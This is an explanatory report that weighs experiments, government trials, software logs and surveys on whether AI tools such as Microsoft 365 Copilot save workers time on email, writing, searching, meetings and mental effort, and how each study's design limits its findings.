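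Mistakes also have few consequences in an experiment, where a participant who chooses the wrong car does not have to drive it. Noy and Zhang did not require precise facts in their writing tasks, and they expect the need to check ChatGPT's output to reduce the saving in real jobs. Irons and colleagues likewise think that professionals who depend on their data might be less willing than the study's participants to accept an AI's explanation. People with more at stake would probably check more, which makes the timed savings on searching an upper estimate for careful work. However, tools have improved since most of these experiments, and a worker who has learned when to trust them can check less.

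How people are paid also affects how fast they work. Noy and Zhang's participants received the same payment for a given text however long it took, so they gained by finishing early. Salaried employees usually don't, and some may want to show their manager how much effort they have put in. The experiment also measured time only until participants submitted the text, which leaves out the time colleagues spend dealing with workslop.

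Finally, participants in an experiment are not given another report to write when they finish one early. If AI cuts the time per document by 40%, an employee who writes 67% more documents spends as long on writing as before (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67). If the saving is 9%, writing about 10% more documents uses up the time saved. So if Gallup's frequent users are right that they spend less time writing, their output cannot have grown enough to use up the time AI saves them, unless they have also handed some of their writing to someone else.

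## Experiments inside companies

Some employers have given an AI tool to randomly chosen employees while everyone continued their usual work. Because these experiments cover weeks or months of real work, including email and contact with colleagues, they can detect changes in collaboration that a timed task cannot. The experiment closest to Gallup's questions uses measurements from software logs instead of self-reports.

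### The Microsoft 365 Copilot experiment

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms to study Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside Microsoft's office programs. Copilot summarizes email conversations and drafts replies in Outlook, summarizes video meetings and lists follow-up tasks in Teams, and drafts text and answers questions about documents in Word.

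The firms joined between September 2023 and April 2024, when each could buy at most 300 Copilot licences. Each recruited employees for the study and randomly assigned at least 50 licences among them. Half of the workers received Copilot and could use it as they liked for about six months. The other half did not, though they may have used other AI tools such as ChatGPT.

Microsoft's logs recorded when people opened emails, attended meetings and edited documents, but not what they wrote. The logs began at least four months before the licences arrived, so Dillon and colleagues could compare how the working week changed over the same months for workers with a licence and colleagues without one.

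| Weekly measure | Average before | Effect of being offered Copilot | Effect of using it regularly | Distinguishable from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours | Yes |
| Time on email outside working hours | 2.2 hours | −0.3 hours | −0.8 hours | Yes |
| Emails read | 158 | −7 | −21 | Yes |
| Email conversations replied to | 13.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 | No |
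| Time in Teams meetings | 5.2 hours | +0.1 hours | +0.2 hours | No |
| Time in Word | 1.6 hours | +0.1 hours | +0.2 hours | No |
| Documents completed | 0.8 | 0.0 | +0.1 | No |

### Being offered the tool and using it

The two effects differ because the effect of being offered Copilot is an average over everyone with a licence, and many of them seldom used it. About 90% tried Copilot at least once, but the average worker used it in only 41% of the weeks. The average at individual firms ranged from 6% to 75%.

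To estimate the effect of using Copilot, the researchers could not simply compare users with non-users, because of selection. They scaled up the effect of the offer instead:

effect of regular use = effect of the offer ÷ increase in the share of regular users due to the offer.

People counted as regular users if they used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The offer of Copilot reduced email time by 1.29 hours, and regular use reduced it by 3.56 hours. This implies that the offer raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points (1.29 ÷ 3.56 ≈ 0.36).

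This calculation assumes that Copilot saved no time for people who used it in fewer than half of the weeks. If it saved them half an hour, the formula attributes that time to the regular users, and 3.6 hours is too high. According to Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, a 2026 revision of the paper counts anyone who used the tool as a user, which was 80% of those offered it, and looks at the second half of the trial. The effect of the offer hardly changed, at 1.4 hours, but under this broader definition the effect of use fell to about two hours, or 17% of email time.

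An employer deciding whether to buy Copilot for all staff needs to know the effect of offering licences, since some will go unused. Gallup's frequent AI users are closer to the experiment's regular users, but probably use AI more than most of that group, because opening Copilot once every other week was enough to count as regular use.

### Email, documents and meetings

Regular users replied to about as many email conversations as before and were no slower to reply, so they did roughly the same email work in less time. The logged reduction in email time is larger than the 2.2 hours a week that American users of generative AI say it saves them across their whole job. But these workers had more email time to save, since email took up more than a quarter of their typical working week.

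Some of the missing email time may have moved elsewhere. The log starts counting when a worker opens an email and stops when they leave it and don't open another for 15 minutes. A worker who reads Copilot's summary of ten emails opens fewer of them, so the log may miss some of the time spent reading the summary. Regular users also gained four hours a week of what Dillon and colleagues call concentration time, meaning blocks of at least half an hour in the working day without Outlook. This definition also includes long meetings and lunch breaks.

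Time in Word did not fall. For regular users, the 95% confidence interval runs from about ten minutes less a week to 39 minutes more. Documents that several people worked on were finished in about nine days instead of twelve, while documents with a single editor took as long as before. But these figures measure the time from the first edit until 90% of the edits are done, which includes days when nobody is writing, such as those spent waiting for a colleague's comments. Copilot may have helped people keep up with each other's changes.

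Workers used Copilot more in Teams than in any other program, yet they spent as long in meetings as before. The interval for regular users runs from about two minutes less a week to 24 minutes more, which rules out any sizeable average reduction. People with a licence joined late or left early slightly more often, in 31.5% of meetings instead of 31%. The logs cover only scheduled Teams meetings, so the figures would not change if someone asked Copilot a question instead of calling a colleague for five minutes.

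### How the logs compare with Gallup's four items

| Gallup's item | What frequent AI users reported | What the Copilot logs recorded for regular users |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Less time | No direct measure, but 21 fewer emails read a week |
| Writing | Less time | 3.6 hours less on reading and writing email, no detectable change in Word |
| Collaboration | Mostly no change | No detectable change in meeting time or in conversations replied to |
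| Mental effort | Mostly no change | No measure |

The logs and Gallup's survey agree most closely on collaboration. The logs support what respondents said about writing only if much of that writing is email, and Outlook's log does not separate writing email from reading it. Email also involves other people, so one employee might report the time saved under writing and another under collaboration. Most of Gallup's respondents noticed no change in collaboration, which suggests that most thought of it as meetings and conversations, or that their savings on email were too small to notice.

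Microsoft sells Copilot, and three of the four researchers, Eleanor Dillon, Sonia Jaffe and Nicole Immorlica, work at Microsoft Research. The fourth, Christopher Stanton, is at Harvard Business School. Microsoft's marketing team recruited the firms, and the firms may have picked employees who were especially likely to benefit. Random assignment still makes the comparison within each firm fair, and finding no effect on meetings, where people used Copilot most, does little to help Microsoft market it. A larger limitation is that the experiment ended in October 2024, and the AI tools of November 2026 can do far more.

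### Individuals and pairs at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble that examined collaboration more directly. The researchers randomly assigned 791 professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants spent a full working day developing a solution to a real problem in their own business unit, and the best proposals went to the unit's leaders. Several independent evaluators judged the quality of the proposals.

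Individuals with AI produced proposals about as good as those from pairs without it. A pair uses twice as much working time as an individual, so on this task AI could replace the second person's time without lowering quality.

The AI also supplied some of the second person's expertise. Without it, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups made more balanced proposals when they used it. People who used AI also reported more positive and fewer negative emotions than those who worked alone without it. This is some evidence against the idea that working with a machine instead of a colleague is unpleasant, but it doesn't answer Gallup's question about mental effort, because people can enjoy work that makes them think hard.

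The researchers decided who worked with whom, so the experiment could not show whether Procter & Gamble's staff would choose to see less of their colleagues or hold fewer meetings if they had AI. AI mainly improved the ideas that people generated. Human judgement remained useful for choosing among them, which teams often do in meetings. If each member brings better proposals, the team may have more to discuss.

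AI may also replace contact outside meetings. A chemist who asks a chatbot how customers might react to a new bottle avoids a short conversation with someone in marketing, but both still attend the weekly project meeting for its scheduled hour. The chemist could correctly report both that AI has taken over part of a colleague's role and that time spent on collaboration has hardly changed.

*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a companion report on the Microsoft experiment, suggests another reason. If AI takes notes and summarizes decisions, meetings become more useful, so workers may do more of their work in them, such as brainstorming, instead of attending fewer meetings.

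### The British government's trials

British government departments tested the same product from late 2024, but they relied mainly on users' own reports. The largest trial, which had no comparison group, gave Copilot to 20,000 employees of 12 organizations from October to December 2024. In the survey for the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 7,115 users estimated that they saved 26 minutes a day on average. Over five days that comes to 2.2 hours, the same as the American average for users of generative AI.

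The estimates by task were 24 minutes for drafting documents, 19 for making presentations and nine for communication tasks such as scheduling meetings. More than 70% of users agreed that Copilot reduced the time they spent searching for information. Staff in most grades found it most effective for drafting, but those in the most senior grades named collaboration in Teams. Their answer is one of the few signs in these trials that AI saves time on work with others, and it may reflect how much of their day senior officials spend in meetings.

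The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which took part in that trial, also ran a longer one with 3,549 licences. DWP (2026) compared 1,716 users with 2,535 employees who had no licence, adjusting for rank, type of job and keenness on AI. Users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, so selection could still explain part of the difference between the groups. The evaluation also had no measurements from before the trial.

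DWP estimated an average saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks, including 26 minutes on searching for information and 25 on writing emails. These figures are hard to reconcile. If 19 minutes is the total, some other tasks must have taken longer with Copilot. If it is the average for each task, someone who did all eight every day would save about two and a half hours, though only 30% of users said they saved more than an hour. Still, Gallup's respondents also reported spending less time on searching and writing.

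The Department for Business and Trade asked staff to keep a diary of their Copilot use for a week. For each task, they recorded how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) calculates the saving as

time saved = estimated time without Copilot − time with Copilot.

If the person did not use the result, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the department counted all the time spent as a loss. Twenty minutes spent on pictures for a presentation that would otherwise have had none therefore counted as −20 minutes. Most surveys of time saved do not make this correction.

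After this correction, most uses still saved a little time, and written tasks saved the most. Generating images and scheduling took longer with Copilot. The cross-government survey had reported a saving on scheduling, but the diaries contained only 14 scheduling tasks, too few to show whether Copilot saves time on them. The evaluation found no evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. The department interviewed only six staff without Copilot, and they had noticed no improvement in colleagues who had it.

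HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, allocated 3,000 Copilot licences at random. According to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, participants reported saving 2–3% of their working week, or about an hour, after HMRC adjusted the estimate for uneven use and for bias in who answered the survey. This is less than half the cross-government figure, which suggests that unadjusted answers from willing users overstate the time saved.

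| Trial | Who received Copilot | Source of the time figures | Comparison group | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 staff across 12 organizations | Self-report | None | 26 minutes a day |
| DWP | 3,549 volunteers and nominees | Self-report | 2,535 non-users, not chosen by lot | 19 minutes a day |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 staff, about 70% of them volunteers | Self-reported diaries and a few observed tasks | A handful of non-users, interviewed or observed | Small for most tasks |
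| HMRC | 3,000 staff chosen by lot | Self-report, adjusted | Random allocation, but the saving is users' own estimate | About an hour a week |

### Experiments that count output

Other company experiments measure finished work instead of hours. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments in which Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and another large company gave a coding assistant to a random subset of their developers. Across 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks (95% confidence interval: about 6% to 46%). If their total hours stayed the same, each task took about a fifth less time (1 ÷ 1.26 ≈ 0.79).

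Two papers from 2026 describe experiments in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports on one involving 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job. The company gave some of them a box of AI-written suggestions to use in their chats with customers. The agents still handled the chats, much as an office worker handles an email that Copilot has drafted.

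The other experiment changed the job. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) covers 647 workers over 17 days in August 2024. In the treatment group, an AI agent conducted suitable chats under the workers' supervision, and the workers still handled the rest themselves. They would presumably report spending less time writing, but because their employer had reassigned the writing, not because they had found a quicker way to do it. Alibaba paid workers by the number of chats, including those the AI handled, so they had good reason to spend any time they saved on more chats.

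### Whether whole teams have to adopt AI

Dillon and colleagues think coordination explains why email time fell and meeting time did not. People can change how they deal with their inbox without asking anyone, but to shorten a meeting they have to persuade everyone else in it.

Suppose eight people meet for an hour, using 480 minutes of working time. If one of them leaves ten minutes early and reads the AI's summary afterwards, the total falls by ten minutes, or 2%. If all eight agree to finish ten minutes early because nobody needs to repeat the decisions for the notes, it falls by 80 minutes. The small rise in late arrivals and early departures in the experiment fits this account, since these are the only changes to a meeting that a person can make alone.

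Patterns of use are also consistent with this. At firms where few people used Copilot, those who did were more likely to use it for email, while users at firms with high use more often used it in Teams. The tool may therefore be more valuable in meetings when several participants have it. But the firms also differed in other ways, including the training they offered, and those with many meetings may simply have had more use for Copilot.

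A more direct test did not support this. Dillon and colleagues split the workers by the share of their close coworkers who had a licence and estimated Copilot's effect separately in each half. Meeting time did not fall in either half. Workers completed shared documents faster, and the gain was larger in the half where more coworkers had Copilot, but that difference could be due to chance.

That test was weak, because even in the half with more licences, only 37% of close coworkers had one on average. If licences were spread independently, the chance that all five coworkers in a worker's meeting had Copilot would be less than 1% (0.37⁵ ≈ 0.007), compared with 59% if coverage were 90%. Licences probably cluster within teams, which would raise the first figure, but meetings where everyone had the tool must still have been uncommon.

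The argument could also be wrong. Meetings may last as long as they do because people need to talk things through, and a summary does not speed that up. If so, giving Copilot to everyone would barely change meeting time. Dillon and colleagues looked for changes in how people used meetings and found little beyond some additional large meetings at the start, which were probably Copilot training sessions.

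Gallup's data could help distinguish these explanations. Frequent AI use is about three times as common in technology as in retail. If meetings change once most of a team uses AI, frequent users in technology should report a change in collaboration more often than frequent users in retail. Jobs in the two industries also differ in many other ways, so comparing technology teams with high and low AI use would be a better test.

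The cleanest test would give Copilot to every member of some randomly chosen teams and to nobody in the others. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a small step in this direction, an experiment at the clothing retailer Gap Inc. in which 388 employees, all with access to Copilot, worked in pairs on a document. Randomly chosen pairs had to follow a procedure for using the AI together, and the others worked as they liked. The experiment took place in a single day, which was too short for employees' calendars to change.

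HMRC now has enough Copilot licences to equip entire teams. It bought 32,000 and planned to reach 50,000 in 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI*. If some teams receive licences months before others, comparing their calendars could show whether meetings get shorter once everyone attending has Copilot.

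## Software logs and time diaries

Few employers assign AI at random, so most records of working time describe people who chose to use it or whose jobs happen to suit it. These records don't rely on anyone's memory of work before AI, but selection is again a problem because AI users may have worked differently even before they started using it. A log or diary's value as evidence about AI therefore depends mainly on which workers the researchers compare.

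### Developers with free access to GitHub Copilot

Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, used a comparison that is close to random assignment. GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, began selling GitHub Copilot in June 2022 for $10 a month. The tool suggested code as a developer typed and at first had no chat function. It is a different product from Microsoft 365 Copilot.

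GitHub gave the tool free of charge to people who maintained popular open-source projects. It ranked the projects by a secret formula and drew a cut-off, which it also kept secret. Developers could not aim for a line they didn't know about, so those just inside it were probably much like those just outside. The researchers estimated

effect of free access = average just inside the cut-off − average just outside it.

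Their data cover 187,489 developers, observed every week for two years. GitHub logs each public action, and the researchers sorted these actions into types. Coding included uploading code and proposing changes to other people's projects. Project management included dealing with bug reports, planning, and reviewing changes others had proposed.

With free access, the share of coding in developers' logged actions was 5.4 percentage points higher, from a baseline of about 44%, and the share of project management was 10 points lower, from a baseline of about 40%. These are shares of actions, not of time, so an hour spent reviewing a colleague's code and a click to close a bug report may each count as one action.

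According to Hoffmann and colleagues, developers with free access to Copilot also worked in projects with 17 fewer peers, compared with a baseline of 22. They uploaded more code directly and asked for fewer reviews. The researchers think Copilot solved problems that developers would otherwise have posted on a project's public board for help. But part of the drop in peers came from a move to smaller projects, and working with fewer people doesn't necessarily mean spending less time working with others.

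The direction of these changes is more credible than their size. GitHub did not tell developers that they qualified, and free access raised the share who ever used Copilot by only about six percentage points. Scaling up the effect on project management in the way Dillon and colleagues did for email gives

−10 points ÷ 0.061 ≈ −160 points

for each additional user, which is impossible, because a share that starts at 40% can fall by 40 points at most. Perhaps users changed how their colleagues worked too, or the projects on either side of the cut-off differed in some way besides access to Copilot. The researchers found the same shift when they matched similar developers and when they compared changes over time, so it is probably not just a product of one method.

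The effects also faded. They peaked in the third quarter, at up to 10% more coding and 27% less project management, and later settled at around 2.5% more coding and 8% less project management. GitHub checked after a year whether developers still qualified, which may explain some of the decline.

Results were similar for developers who used a company email address and so were probably writing code for an employer. However, 45.5% of Copilot use fell in weeks when the developer did nothing in public projects. Companies usually keep their code private, so the data don't cover much of what employed developers do with their colleagues. GitHub supported the study, and two of the five authors work for Microsoft or GitHub.

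### Longer days in occupations exposed to AI

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used time diaries from 2004 to 2023 to find out whether people work longer in occupations more exposed to AI. The diaries come from the American Time Use Survey, a US government survey in which each respondent reports how they spent one day.

The researchers measured exposure by comparing summaries of AI patents with the Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations. An occupation is highly exposed if the patents describe technology for much of its work. Emory Business (2025), published by the business school where Jiang teaches, reports that the workday in highly exposed jobs grew by almost 10%, or a little under 48 minutes on an eight-hour day. Greater exposure was also associated with less leisure, especially away from screens.

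Jiang and colleagues explain the longer hours with a model of a manager and an employee whose interests differ. If AI helps people produce more in an hour without replacing them, each additional hour is worth more to the employer. AI can also help employers monitor staff, which makes it easier to tie pay to effort and get staff to work more. Workers may also accept longer hours because the alternatives to their current job have become less attractive.

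In this account, who benefits from higher productivity depends on competition. Jiang and colleagues found a stronger link between exposure and long hours where competition for jobs and customers was fierce. Workers there have little bargaining power, so the gains often go to firms or their customers. For example, an employee who writes a report in half the time would be given a second one.

The study provides little evidence about chatbots. It measures exposure by occupation, so an accountant counts as exposed even if she has never used AI. Most of the diaries also predate ChatGPT. The researchers found longer hours after its release as well, but they had only about a year of diaries from that period.

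Remote work could explain part of the later increase. Pabilonia and Vernon (2025) used the same survey to compare remote and on-site workers. Remote workers did fewer hours of paid work than on-site workers before the pandemic, but the difference had largely disappeared by 2023–2024. Many jobs that suit AI can also be done from home, so hours in exposed occupations might have risen even without AI.

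The result also differs from the Danish records, which Humlum and Vestergaard used to rule out an average effect of chatbots on recorded hours larger than 2%. Diaries include unpaid evening work that payroll records may miss, but the gap is large for that alone to explain. The Danish study compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, so it is better evidence of how chatbots affect working hours.

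Neither result contradicts Gallup's respondents, since the four items don't cover total hours, and a person could spend less time searching and writing and still work longer days. The American diaries also record time at work without dividing it into writing, searching or other tasks.

### The report of workdays up to 90 minutes longer

In early November 2026, several news sites reported that AI users work up to 90 minutes longer a day than other employees. Their source was an ActivTrak report dated 29 October. ActivTrak's software records which programs and websites employees use, and the company also sells employers tools to measure the effect of AI on their staff.

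Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reports that ActivTrak analysed the computer activity of 9,140 knowledge workers at 467 companies between 1 April and 25 September 2026. ActivTrak classed AI users by their daily use as light (less than 10 minutes), regular (10 to 45 minutes) or heavy (more than 45 minutes over at least five sessions).

AI users' workdays averaged 8.4 to 9.1 hours, depending on the group, compared with 7.6 hours for non-users, a gap of 48 to 90 minutes. These figures measure the span of the workday, which can include lunch and other breaks, so the extra time was not necessarily all work.

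ActivTrak compared different people over the same months, not the same people before and after they started using AI. *'The goal can't simply be AI usage'* (Moore, 2026) nevertheless describes the gap in its headline as "90 minutes extra every day", and ActivTrak's Gabriela Mauch said that AI "contributes to longer workdays". As Tech Times UK points out, the data would look the same if people with long workdays were more likely to use AI.

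The way ActivTrak defined its groups could create some of the gap. Suppose two people each use AI for six minutes an hour. One works seven hours, reaches 42 minutes and counts as a regular user. The other works nine hours, reaches 54 minutes and counts as a heavy user. Heavy users would then have longer days on average even if AI had no effect on anyone's hours.

A year earlier, ActivTrak had found a much smaller gap. AI users' workdays were eight minutes longer than other employees', HRTech Cube's *ActivTrak* reports. AI use has become heavier since, but the comparison group has probably changed too. ActivTrak says 80% of the employees in its data have adopted AI, so the remaining non-users may include many people with short hours or little desk work.

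Heavy AI users also had shorter stretches of uninterrupted work, averaging 37.8 minutes compared with 48.2 for light users. Heavy users switched between programs 1.1 times an hour, compared with 0.95 for non-users. *Digital Fragmentation and Generative AI Use Across 103 Million Application Events* (Vaid and Whillans, 2026) says that knowledge workers switch programs thousands of times a day and lose nearly a tenth of the work year to it. ActivTrak's counts are so much lower that it must be counting only certain kinds of switches.

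People who used AI inside their main work program switched less often (0.6 times an hour) than people who opened a chatbot in a browser (1.7 to 4.2 times an hour). If researchers count every chatbot visit as an interruption to focused work, frequent users will appear less focused, even though someone who writes a report in one window and checks facts with a chatbot in another may be concentrating on the report the whole time.

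### Email and chat before and after AI

ActivTrak did follow the same people over time for an earlier report, published in March 2026. It compared the activity of 10,584 AI users in the 180 days before and after they started using AI, according to Fortune (2026). Time on email rose 104% and time on chat 145%, while the average stretch of focused work became 9% shorter. ActivTrak found no type of activity on which AI users saved time, and it concluded that "AI does not reduce workloads".

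The result on email is the opposite of what Dillon and colleagues found when they gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to randomly chosen workers. Copilot reduced the time those workers spent on email. Workers in the experiment initially spent 11.7 hours a week on email, and a 104% increase would have brought that to almost 24. The two studies covered different tools, and an assistant built into an email program is more likely to save time there than a separate chatbot. Even so, it is hard to see why a chatbot would double email time.

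As in Makridis's panel, following the same people does not separate the effects of AI from those of other changes in the same months. New employees, for instance, may receive little email in their first weeks and start using AI once they have settled in.

Other figures from ActivTrak also make a large effect of AI doubtful. Altemus (2026), of the company's research group, reports that most employees spend less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools, or about five minutes a day. The average workday fell from 8 hours 53 minutes to 8 hours 44 minutes over the three years to the end of 2025. That average covers 163,638 employees at 1,111 organizations. The smaller group of 10,584 may have been unusual, for instance because they used AI more than most or had growing workloads.

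All these employees also work for organizations that monitor their computers. Some may keep a program open or send more messages because they know the software is recording them. This doesn't necessarily bias a comparison between users and non-users, but it makes their working days a poor guide to those of employees elsewhere.

### More code but few more releases

Software development leaves a record at several stages, so researchers can check whether a faster step leads to more finished work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, with records of when and how they used AI. They matched developers who started using an AI tool with similar developers and compared changes in the two groups' activity.

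The effect on coding activity grew with each generation of tools. The researchers measured it in commits, the sets of changes that developers save to a project. Tools that complete code as a developer types raised commits by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with agents that work alongside a developer and 180% with agents that work on their own. But according to MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer teaches, developers who used AI started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, the versions that people can install and use. LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) puts the increases at 741% for code and 20% for releases.

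Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the steps that still depend on people. Before a release, somebody has to decide what the software should do, review the code and test it. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In the model that economists commonly use for such cases, if both kinds of effort are equally important and human effort stays the same,

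output compared with before = (½ × g⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3),

where g is how many times as much the AI side produces. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity: (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. An increase of 180% means that g is 2.8, which gives 1.24, or 24% more output. Even if g were infinite, output would rise by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the result is close to the increase in releases that the researchers found.

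Developers were not assigned these tools at random. Someone about to start a big project has good reason to get an AI tool, and their coding would have increased anyway. Cui and colleagues did assign a coding assistant at random and found a 26% increase in completed tasks, somewhat below the 40% increase in commits for the simplest tools. An agent may also save its work more often than a person would, which would raise the number of commits but not the amount of software. These problems cast more doubt on the 180% figure than on the conclusion that releases grew much less than coding.

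The extra software also seems to have attracted few additional users. In four major app marketplaces, the researchers found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage.

Office documents go through similar stages. Suppose an employee takes four hours to write a proposal, and two managers then take three working days to comment on it. If AI cuts the writing to two hours, the employee can correctly tell Gallup that writing takes less time and collaboration is unchanged, but the client receives the proposal only two hours sooner. If the employee uses the saved time to write twice as many proposals, the managers have twice as many to read.

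### Conflicting records of collaboration

Most of the frequent AI users Gallup surveyed reported no change in collaboration. Software logs give conflicting results on this, and only the experiment that assigned AI at random clearly matches what these employees reported.

| Record | Whom it compares | Measure of work with others | Difference with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Developers just inside and just outside a cut-off | Project management as a share of logged actions | 10 points lower |
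| HRTech Cube, on ActivTrak's 2025 report | AI users and non-users | Time on collaboration | 17 minutes longer |
| Fortune, on ActivTrak's March 2026 report | The same AI users before and after | Time on chat | 145% longer |
| Dillon and colleagues | Workers with and without a licence, chosen by lot | Time in scheduled Teams meetings | No detectable change |

The records disagree partly because they count different things as working with others. On GitHub, it often means asking people, sometimes strangers, for help with code. An AI coding tool can provide much of that help, but it can't take an employee's place in a weekly meeting.

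ActivTrak's figures are harder to reconcile with the survey. If time on chat typically more than doubled when people started using AI, many frequent users should have noticed. Either the 10,584 employees were unusual, or Gallup's respondents did not count messages as collaboration. The survey is also consistent with large changes among a minority of frequent users.

The logs offer only indirect evidence about searching and writing. The developers on GitHub posted fewer problems for others to solve, which is consistent with less time searching for help. They also produced more code, but most office workers don't mean code when they talk about writing. ActivTrak's increase in email time would suggest more writing, not less, although email time includes reading.

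### What software logs miss

Logs can make AI appear to add work when it only moves work onto the screen. Suppose an employee used to spend ten minutes asking a colleague about a customer in person, and now spends five minutes asking a chatbot. Her computer's log shows five more minutes of activity and no reduction in collaboration, because it never recorded the conversation. But she has saved five minutes, and her colleague has saved ten.

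The same can happen with thinking. Someone who used to plan a speech on a walk may now plan it with a chatbot. The log then records half an hour that it would have missed before, even if the speech took just as long to prepare. A time diary would include the walk if the person counted it as work, but it would not separate planning from writing.

Software logs can also miss AI use. ActivTrak measures how deeply employees have adopted AI by their active time in AI applications. It would not count a work question that an employee asks a chatbot on a personal phone, and it could classify that employee as a non-user.

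Even for the programs it tracks, a log doesn't record why someone opened them. Twenty minutes in an email program could mean writing a difficult reply, searching for an old attachment or reading a colleague's comments. Those would belong under three different items in Gallup's survey, and only the employee can say which. The log also doesn't show how hard the work was. An employee who switches between programs more often may find it tiring, or may just have the chatbot open in another window.

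## Surveys and interviews on mental effort and colleagues

Most frequent AI users told Gallup that neither their mental effort nor their collaboration had changed. Other researchers asked narrower questions, such as how hard it is to judge a chatbot's answer or whom people turn to when they are stuck, and many of their respondents reported a change.

### Effort by type of thinking

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. About 72% of the participants were under 35, and only 20 lived in the United States. Six of the seven researchers work for Microsoft, though nearly all participants used ChatGPT.

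Each participant described three occasions on which they had used AI for work, which gave the researchers 936 usable examples. For each example, participants compared how much effort six kinds of thinking took with and without AI. The six come from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals common in education. They could skip any kind that the task did not involve.

| Kind of thinking | Less effort with AI | About the same | More effort with AI |
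|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Organizing and summarizing ideas | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Breaking down a problem | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Judging quality | 55% | 29% | 16% |

AI helped least with judging quality. The participants' written explanations suggest this was because they no longer had to gather information themselves but did have to verify what the AI gave them. A lawyer who asked ChatGPT for laws relevant to a case found that it tended to invent support for his argument, so he spent valuable time checking. Another participant found that fitting AI-written code into existing code took more effort than writing it by hand. Lee and colleagues describe a shift from carrying out a task to "stewardship", in which people instruct the AI, steer it and judge its output while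 remaining responsible for the result.

Participants' ratings support this shift less strongly than their explanations do. They reported less effort about three and a half times as often as more effort, even for judging quality. Checking may therefore make up a larger share of the remaining effort, but in most of these examples it did not become harder.

Participants who were more confident that the AI could do a task reported less effort for five of the six kinds of thinking. The link was strongest for judging quality, where each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 0.23 points less effort on a scale from −2 to +2. Participants who were more confident in their own ability reported slightly more effort when they judged or applied the AI's answers.

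Less effort can also mean that people skipped critical thinking. Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. In the researchers' model, each additional point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of critical thinking (e^−0.69 ≈ 0.50). This is a correlation, and an easy task might both raise confidence in the AI and require less thought. A sales representative with a daily quota said there was little time to think about the result. Someone who wrote marketing campaigns with ChatGPT left the checking to another part of the team, so some of the effort moved to colleagues. Lee and colleagues also noticed that some participants confused less effort overall with less effort in thinking critically.

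These participants mostly reported less effort, while most of Gallup's frequent users reported no change. One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues asked about single tasks for which people had used AI, and such tasks fill only part of the week. In the GenAI Adoption Tracker, workers who use generative AI spend about 6.4 of 40 hours on it. Suppose their effort during those hours falls from 6 to 4 on a ten-point scale and stays at 6 for the rest of the week:

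average effort = (6.4 × 4 + 33.6 × 6) ÷ 40 ≈ 5.7.

Few people would notice a drop from 6 to 5.7. Frequent users probably spend more hours with AI than this, but even if they spent twice as many, the average would be about 5.4.

### More work at a technology company

The rest of the week can also become more demanding. *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026) reports on an eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 employees. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, the two researchers, from the University of California, Berkeley, observed people at work two days a week between April and December 2025 and conducted about forty interviews with staff in engineering, product, design and other departments.

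Employees picked up their pace, took on more kinds of tasks and worked during more of the day, often though nobody had told them to, according to a passage quoted in disassociated's *Those thinking AI will reduce their workloads might be mistaken* (2026). In some surveys, by contrast, workers said their employers had come to expect more.

They also did more things at once. In an excerpt quoted in a blog post by Willison (2026), a software developer, Ranganathan and Ye describe people who wrote code by hand while an AI wrote an alternative version. Others ran several AI agents in parallel or revived tasks they had long put off, because the AI could "handle them" in the background. Each task may have required less thought, but a programmer running three agents also has to remember what each one is doing and decide which needs attention first. Willison recognizes the effect from his own programming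 and calls the productivity boost exhausting.

Harvard Business Review's *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* warns that the initial surge in productivity can give way to mental fatigue, burnout and poorer decisions. It recommends that companies agree on an "AI practice", with deliberate pauses, tasks done in sequence and more contact with other people.

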